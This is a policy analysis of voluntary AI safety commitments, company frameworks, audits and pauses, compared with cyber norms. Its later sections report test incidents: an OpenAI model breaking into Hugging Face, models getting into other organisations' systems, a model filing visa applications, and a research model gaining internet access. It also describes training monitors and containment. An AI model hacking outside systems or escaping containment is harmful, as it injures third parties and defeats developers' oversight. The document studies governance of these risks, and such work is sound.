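Most of the remaining commitments are to take action, such as assessing risks and investing in better safeguards. In the reporting pledges, companies promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, to be open about how they are carrying it out, and to explain how outsiders are involved. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm would be disproportionate to the public benefit. They may also change their approach if they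 publicly explain why.

### A scorecard built on public evidence

Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

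The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The table lists some of the easiest and hardest indicators.

| Indicator | Companies credited, of 16 | Basis for the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | Public documents, which also help to sell the product |
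| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
| Share information on risks through a forum | 7 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Red-team for every risk on the list | 2 | Exercises by OpenAI and Anthropic |
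| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Anthropic's security standard |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | None |

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent. Much of that average comes from the half of companies that made no sound or image models and passed automatically. Those that did make them still averaged 84 percent. Many followed the standard of an industry coalition that had existed since 2021, so they might have done much of this labelling without the commitments.

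Security for model weights had the lowest average score. The average is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section, but only the lower figure is possible. Eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't be above 21 percent.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, because the researchers gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish information, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its most valuable files. Some of the eleven zeros for security may therefore belong to companies with adequate protections. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed something about their precautions, which shows that some disclosure was possible.

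The scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The researchers also doubted whether promises as broad as "advancing privacy" meant much.

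The companies that signed in July averaged 69 percent and the September group averaged 45 percent, but this gap may not show that the commitments worked. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, scored 37 percent, much like the smaller companies that joined later. This supports their explanation, since signing early does not seem to have helped Inflection.

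The study mainly criticizes the lack of any system for monitoring the commitments or telling the public how companies were carrying them out. It recommends that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did and what they would not have done otherwise. These reports would still rely on each company's own account of what it would have done without the promise, but companies do not currently provide even that account.

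### Who published a safety framework

It is easier to check whether a company has published a document. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By the December 2025 version, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories, and 12 companies had published a framework. At least eight of the 20 signatories had therefore not published one, ten months after the deadline.

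Ten of the 12 frameworks came from original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia. METR lists no framework from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. The promise to publish did little to get Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16, to release a framework as most of the others had.

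Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The Seoul commitments came later, so they cannot have caused those three frameworks, though they may have made them harder to abandon. They more plausibly caused the others. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies, and by the end of 2025 there were nine more. The UK government was still adding signatories to the commitments on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit.

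Nine of the 12 frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The Seoul text covers both, but only six companies have both kinds of condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere has neither. Amazon, Naver and xAI say when they would hold back a release, but METR found no conditions for halting development in their frameworks.

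This matters because a model can do harm before its release. Staff use it, thieves can steal it, and it can act on its own during testing, as an OpenAI model did in 2026.

### Known lapses

At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised. When asked about this, the British government called the new Seoul commitments a "historic first".

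When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it reported several lapses in its own compliance. It had completed one round of tests three days late, according to the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Others were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much riskier.

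These are small failures, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting them, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them. But it dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval from three months to six, and it dropped the fixed margin because its methods could not measure it reliably. Both changes are defensible, but they also show that a company faces little consequence for missing a requirement it can rewrite.

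### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels, with stronger models needing higher levels. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

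The table follows the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Main changes to the policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Kept the rule against training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, but made the required tests and safeguards less specific |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
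| May 2025 | Stopped requiring the third level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Replaced the unilateral promise to pause with conditional promises, published goals and regular risk reports |
| April 2026 | Stated that the company may still pause in other circumstances |

Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to meet it by applying its third level of safeguards to a model. The company argued that the main danger at this level was a large number of people misusing an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That may be right, but the timing means outsiders can't be sure whether Anthropic held this view before it needed a reason for the change.

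When Anthropic (2026) announced the February 2026 version, it gave three reasons for giving up the unilateral pause. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

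The argument for dropping the promise is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise before the promise had forced it to fall behind.

Two conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing catastrophic risk. "Highly capable" here means roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI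 progress. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic says it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic mostly added reporting commitments. It will publish risk reports every three to six months and pay outside experts to review those on its most capable models. It will also hire a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its own procedures. It calls its new safety goals public targets and says they are not "hard commitments". Outsiders can check these reporting pledges much more easily than the restraint pledge they replaced, but a company can keep all of them while training a model it considers dangerous.

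The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Signatories may change their approach if they explain why, as Anthropic did, but they agreed to keep risks below a threshold or not build the model. In its risk reports, Anthropic instead explains whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. A company could honestly conclude that they do even if the risks exceed any threshold it would have set in 2024. No one is responsible for deciding whether that breaks the Seoul commitments.

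### The critics' reply

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred that it do this openly rather than quietly change the policy just before a release.

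In Anthropic's defence, the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives the personal views of an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The author accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably. A commenter replied that this was no accident, because Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

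The defence is right that the 2023 policy gave Anthropic a way out of its promise to stop, and a careful reader would have found it. But promises like this one affect decisions mainly through what people believe about them. If staff, critics and governments thought Anthropic would stop, some of them will have acted on that belief, perhaps in deciding whether to work there or to push for a law. The retreat also makes it easier for other companies to drop their own promises to stop, since Anthropic, which started the practice, no longer has one.

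Anthropic's record contains decent evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet the framework's third level, and that some other companies then built similar ones. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and a deadline tied to a launch plausibly got engineers to build them sooner.

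### OpenAI reaches its own top threshold

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which limited a model's deployment or development according to its level of risk. The April 2025 revision, *Preparedness Framework v2*, requires sufficient safeguards before a model with "High" capabilities is released. A model with "Critical" capabilities, which could make a new kind of severe harm possible, also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

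The revision drew two objections. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) pointed to a clause that lets the company change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. OpenAI's framework therefore included Anthropic's argument about competition almost a year earlier, as an exception to the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

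In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. By 1 September the company was sure it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Meanwhile, during a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as evidence of growing risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and put its largest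 training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

This is the best test so far of a promise to hold back. The framework called for safeguards during development, and OpenAI slowed down and added some. Its new monitoring checks everything its most capable models write during reinforcement learning, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 percent to the computing required. A company that took its framework lightly would not have easily accepted that much extra computing.

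It is unclear how much of the pause was due to the framework. A company whose model has just broken into another company has good reasons to stop for two weeks regardless of its policies, including lawsuits and angry customers. The two causes arose within weeks of each other, and OpenAI has not said what it would have done about Astra alone.

The break-in also exposed a weakness in all such frameworks. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that depends on a capability threshold takes effect only after the company detects the capability. A company with poor tests can therefore follow its policy and still have no protection when it needs it.

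OpenAI was still applying the framework when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it. The new version may be stricter. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal.

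### From promises to legal duties

Three sets of rules have taken up parts of these commitments. Anthropic's February announcement says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have all begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. For the companies they cover, publishing a framework is now a requirement, not just a promise made in Seoul.

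The California law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The duty to comply is important because a company that ignored its own policy previously risked only embarrassment. Now the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. That amount is trivial for companies of this size, but a court case would reveal documents the public would otherwise never see.

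The law leaves most of the content to the company. According to the passage METR quotes, a developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer sets those thresholds itself. If a company has to obey whatever it publishes, its lawyers will prefer to publish less. Anthropic did not give this incentive as a reason for its 2026 rewrite, and the reasons it gave are enough to explain the rewrite, so there is no good evidence yet that the law has weakened any company's promises.

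The EU code is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily, but they can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. For each major risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The unreached tier is useful because once a model reaches a framework's top tier, such as OpenAI's Critical level, the framework has no further provisions for stronger models unless the company adds another tier. Under the code, signatories should also go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This preserves some of the restraint in the Seoul text, though companies still make that judgment themselves.

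One visible result is that Anthropic and OpenAI now have separate documents for legal requirements and voluntary commitments. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy apart from its Frontier Compliance Framework partly because its own idea of catastrophic risk differs from the definition in California's law. OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It has sections on risk tiers, on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and on reporting serious incidents to outsiders. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which METR does not list among the risks in OpenAI's 2025 voluntary framework.

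Separate documents make it easier to tell a company's legal duties from its voluntary commitments. They also make the commitments easier to drop, because the company can remove them without changing the document that covers its legal duties.

It is unclear whether the White House commitments of 2023 still apply. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments, and his administration's September 2026 accord with AI companies is a separate agreement. State laws now cover safety frameworks, but the 2023 text does not specify whether a state law counts as regulation, or whether a law on one of the eight subjects releases a company from its commitments on the other seven. A company that has stopped sharing information or paying bounties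 could therefore say that its commitment had expired, and nobody has the authority to overrule it.

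## The AI pledges of 2026

The White House commitments of 2023 left open who would audit the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, asks each company to find an outside auditor. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term but left legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*

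*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed some of their own work that autumn and proposed wider limits on the industry.

### Six signatories and four layers of control

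Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft did not, although it is developing its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP report, puts the text at under 400 words.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the pledge, which has four "layers". In the first, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and makes sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second, an internal team checks whether this monitoring works. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks this too. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports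 and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

These are action pledges. None of the layers requires a company to stop training a model or withhold its release, even if the controls have failed, so the accord as written requires less restraint than the Seoul commitments of 2024. The word "unintended" sensibly allows a company to let its model attack a client's network as a paid security test, but outsiders seldom know what a company intended.

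The accord may not have required much change either. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

### The deadlines

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and the last column of the table adds what an outsider could check.

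| Due | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either of them discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
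| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping the accord | Whether the company reports a meeting |

Only the third item clearly requires a company to tell the public anything. The last item is just an aim, so a company whose committee has not met by the end of January could still say it had kept its pledge.

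The deadline for hiring auditors is also, oddly, a month before the deadline for the standards. Hiring auditors early could help if they point out gaps while a company is still designing its controls. But auditors who helped design the controls would be less independent when judging them.

### Who picks the auditors, and what they may see

Each company hires its own auditor. The accord calls for an "independent" one but sets no test of independence, so a company could choose a firm that depends on it for other business.

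The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. An auditor could therefore approve weak controls that work as designed. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with rules that somebody else wrote, but the standards due in January are internal. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes a broader job, "to monitor model safety". That could mean monitoring the models themselves, which would require far more access than reviewing procedures.

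Auditors' level of access is not settled. The accord gives them no right to see training records, unreleased models or staff reports of near misses, and sets no deadline for their work. Their reports go to the board committee and need not be published or given to the government. Separately, Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June asking for a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

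### What follows a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets out no way to hold a company liable. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply. He thought the audit was the accord's most powerful tool, though it would not prevent further incidents. He added that companies cannot simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing.

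The task force is the obvious body to respond to a breach. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. The commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a case under existing law, but one that hired a lenient auditor and said so would run little risk of one.

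According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the task force's first "action". By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Better reporting would help the government learn of failures, and it would help more if companies knew the consequences of not reporting.

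### Pauses that companies announced alone

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic will also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable, which presumably gives staff time to find problems before the model helps build its successor.

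In February, Anthropic had dropped its standing promise to pause, so it had no obligation to do any of this, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A company can evidently show restraint without having promised it. But the delay may not slow AI development much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of its length. This is probably in large part because smaller-scale research continues during the delay and competitors have not stopped. If the estimate is right, the delay matters mainly for the safety work Anthropic gets done during it, which outsiders cannot see.

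OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September for a different reason: a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. It had already paused some reinforcement learning in August, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what has changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which it had described as a goal in September. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

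The pause was still in force when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. The day before, the company had also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI's record gives some reason for caution about such assurances. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

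| Step | What an outsider can observe | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining until January | Much later, the model's release date | When the run would otherwise have begun, and that it has not begun |
| Anthropic holds back general release of new frontier models | Whether a new model goes on sale | That the filters are good enough when releases resume |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before research use | Nothing | All of it |
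| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation for 11 days | Nothing beyond OpenAI's own statements | That the work stopped, and which models the pause covered |
| OpenAI halts a model's rollout | That customers do not get the model | The reason |
| OpenAI contains its training runs | A failure, if a victim notices and reports it | That the containment works and that the halt order takes 35 seconds |

Outsiders can verify the steps that affect products, because customers notice when a model is not released. They have almost no evidence about the steps that affect training and internal use, which are the ones that address models acting on their own before release. The unknown starting point is a particular problem for the Anthropic delay. Training runs slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unready data, and a company could describe such a delay as caution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic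 did so, but only its staff could tell.

The new auditors could change this. An auditor with access to Anthropic's computing logs could check whether a large training run had started, and one inside OpenAI could order a halt and measure how long it took. Whether either company will allow these tests depends on contracts that outsiders have not seen.

### Limits on ability, and the trouble with perplexity

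On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure.

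Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model predicts two words in a passage, giving the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity for models.

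Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that takes little computation, and it keeps improving after models have answered every question on an ordinary exam correctly. However, it does not directly show how far a model exceeds human ability, because language models already beat people at guessing the next word. Someone would still have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous skill.

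Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Companies usually want their models to score well, but under a perplexity limit they would want a worse score, and they could game the test to get one. Suppose a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Its developer could adjust the output to be less confident, so that each correct word gets only 1/4. The perplexity doubles to 4, but the model still ranks the words in the same order and can do nearly everything it could before. A developer could also choose test passages that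 its model predicts poorly.

An independent tester could prevent both tricks by running unmodified models on secret passages. These tests would not detect gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore stop pretraining and use its computers for reinforcement learning instead.

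Kaplan seems right that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. It might still be useful as a rough check on the scale of pretraining, alongside tests of what models can do. Both companies also have a stake in the choice of measure, since it affects which company reaches a limit first. For now, the proposal is not binding. Outsiders cannot recalculate the figures Anthropic published without the full probabilities from its models, including any it has not released.

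### Whether the plans favour the leading firms

Amodei's essay also outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping the rules to their own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

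The charge has some merit. A company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small rival can. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and if the leading companies agree to slow down together, each worries less about being overtaken by the others. But some parts of the plan would restrict the leaders most. The waiting period applies to much stronger models, so it would first affect whoever builds one, and a government with the power to block training could use that power against Anthropic.

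Sacks's objection fits the accord at least as well, though he praised it because the companies were "accepting responsibility". Six large companies will meet regularly to write standards. Musk, who signed the accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The text says it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law "over time", and smaller developers could then be bound by rules that their largest competitors drafted. Meanwhile, the companies can cite the accord against proposals for stricter laws.

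### The proposed Manchester Compact

Also on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

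The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact there could reach the governments that matter most. Neither has shown much interest in strict rules. On 21 September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, China and Britain did not sign. A few days later the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump soon said he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading".

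A text that both could accept would probably be vague, and Britain may be delaying a stronger measure to get it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A British law would cover fewer companies than a G20 promise, but a court could enforce it. The compact has no agreed text or signatories yet, so outsiders can only check whether Britain produces a draft.

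## Which lessons carry over from cyber norms to AI commitments

The table compares the four cyber agreements with the main AI commitments.

| Commitment | Kind of pledge | Who can observe a breach | Who can punish it | Does keeping it serve the promiser? | Did law follow? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | Mostly action, some restraint | Victims and security companies | Victims and their allies | Action does; restraint only sometimes | No treaty; EU law covers similar ground | States built defences; attacks on infrastructure continued |
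| US–China agreement, 2015 | Restraint | Security companies | The other government | Partly, by avoiding sanctions | No | Hacking fell, mostly beforehand; US alleged breaches in 2018 |
| NATO pledge, 2016 | Action | NATO and allies, in private | Allies, by peer pressure | Yes | EU law arrived in parallel | Defences improved, by NATO's account |
| Paris Call, 2018 | Action, restraint implied | Journalists and researchers, by chance | Nobody | Yes, at almost no cost | No, only further voluntary codes | Workshops, guides and the Pall Mall Process |
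| White House commitments, 2023 | Action and reporting | The public, for publications | Nobody | Mostly | In part | Average score of 53 percent on public evidence |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Restraint and reporting | The public, for publications; otherwise only staff | Nobody at first | Publishing does; holding back a model seldom does | Yes, for frameworks | Most companies published; Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause |
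| White House accord, 2026 | Action | Auditors, if they get access | Nobody named | Mostly | Under discussion | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| Company pauses, 2026 | Restraint | Staff; customers, for withheld products | Nobody | Partly, by preventing accidents | No | OpenAI resumed after 11 days; Anthropic's delay continues |

States and companies both readily promised things they largely wanted to do anyway. When they promised restraint, they kept the right to decide when it applied. Each state decides which infrastructure is critical, and each company decides which risks are intolerable. None of these commitments gives anyone the authority to declare a breach.

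Cyber norms and AI commitments differ most in who gets hurt when someone breaks them. People notice a blackout at once, and an ally with badly defended networks endangers other allies, so they ask questions. A company that trains a model without the safeguards it promised may harm nobody for a long time, so outsiders have no reason to complain.

There are only eight cases, and their features overlap. The restraint pledge with the best record, between the United States and China, was also the only one that covered a single practice, had security companies counting the breaches and was backed by sanctions. Nobody can tell from one case which of these features mattered most, so any predictions for AI have to be rough.

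### Promisers publish and build more readily than they hold back

Governments and companies keep promises to publish or build something more often than promises to refrain from an action. NATO members answered the alliance's questionnaires, and states kept setting up cyber response teams while attacks on infrastructure continued.

The best example of a deadline in AI is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 released frameworks around that date, Google DeepMind updated its own, and OpenAI reported on its progress. So many releases at once suggest that the deadline affected at least their timing. The UN questionnaire on the cyber norms has no deadline, and only Czechia has published its answers.

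Companies can fail to keep even an easy promise to act, though. In 2023 companies promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. This costs little, and companies have good reason to advertise a bounty, since outsiders can't claim one they don't know about. Yet Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies an average of only 34 percent on this commitment, and half of them scored zero. All 16 described what their models can do, which helps sell the models. Whether a promise benefits the company may therefore predict compliance better than whether it is a promise to act.

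Pledges of restraint probably also work better than the record suggests, because keeping one produces no visible event. The evidence is moderately good for promises to publish something by a certain date, and weaker for pledges to act in general.

The audit deadlines will test the prediction within weeks. By 31 December, or soon after, all six signatories of the White House accord should have announced a plan for technical controls and said they have hired an auditor. The prediction will have failed if two or more have done neither by the end of January while Anthropic is still holding back new models as it promised.

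Success would prove much less, because hiring an auditor is easy. Stan notes that the audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no findings a year later. A harder test is whether any of the six companies publishes an auditor's finding that one of its controls did not work. NATO has never published its members' results, and the companies have similar reasons to keep theirs private, so publication seems unlikely unless a law requires it.

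### Restraint needs a narrow promise, outside watchers and a believable threat

The US–China agreement is the main support for this prediction. It met all three conditions, although most of the fall in Chinese hacking came before the agreement. Russia's arrest of the REvil gang also fits, since Biden had asked Putin to act against particular criminals. The UN norm on infrastructure failed, and it is broad and attackers who break it have seldom faced serious consequences. Two partial successes and one failure are weak evidence for the prediction, although the reasoning behind it is sound.

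The Seoul promise not to develop or release models with intolerable risks meets none of the three conditions. Companies set their own thresholds, outsiders cannot see unreleased models, and the text contains no penalty. The American government could supply a threat but has shown little wish to. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the accord's launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

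Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. This could work on companies as Obama's sanctions order may have worked on China, but only if they think keeping the accord will spare them something worse.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 partly supports the prediction, because it followed a break-in with an identifiable victim, Hugging Face.

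The prediction would be refuted if a company held back a valuable model for months while a competitor sold one just as good, with no law, injured party or outside monitor pushing it to. Anthropic's current hold on general releases could become such a case, because customers can see it and it will become expensive if rivals release stronger models. But Anthropic will judge for itself when its misuse filters are good enough, and a hold of a few weeks would be weak evidence against the prediction.

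### Companies rewrite promises that begin to cost them

The evidence for this comes almost entirely from AI. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in the month the company first had to meet it, and later gave up its unilateral promise to pause. OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model.

Governments have less opportunity to rewrite their commitments, because no state can edit on its own a text that every UN member has endorsed. Instead, they tend to deny breaches, as Russia does, or to announce their own interpretation of a commitment, as the United States did when it joined the Paris Call.

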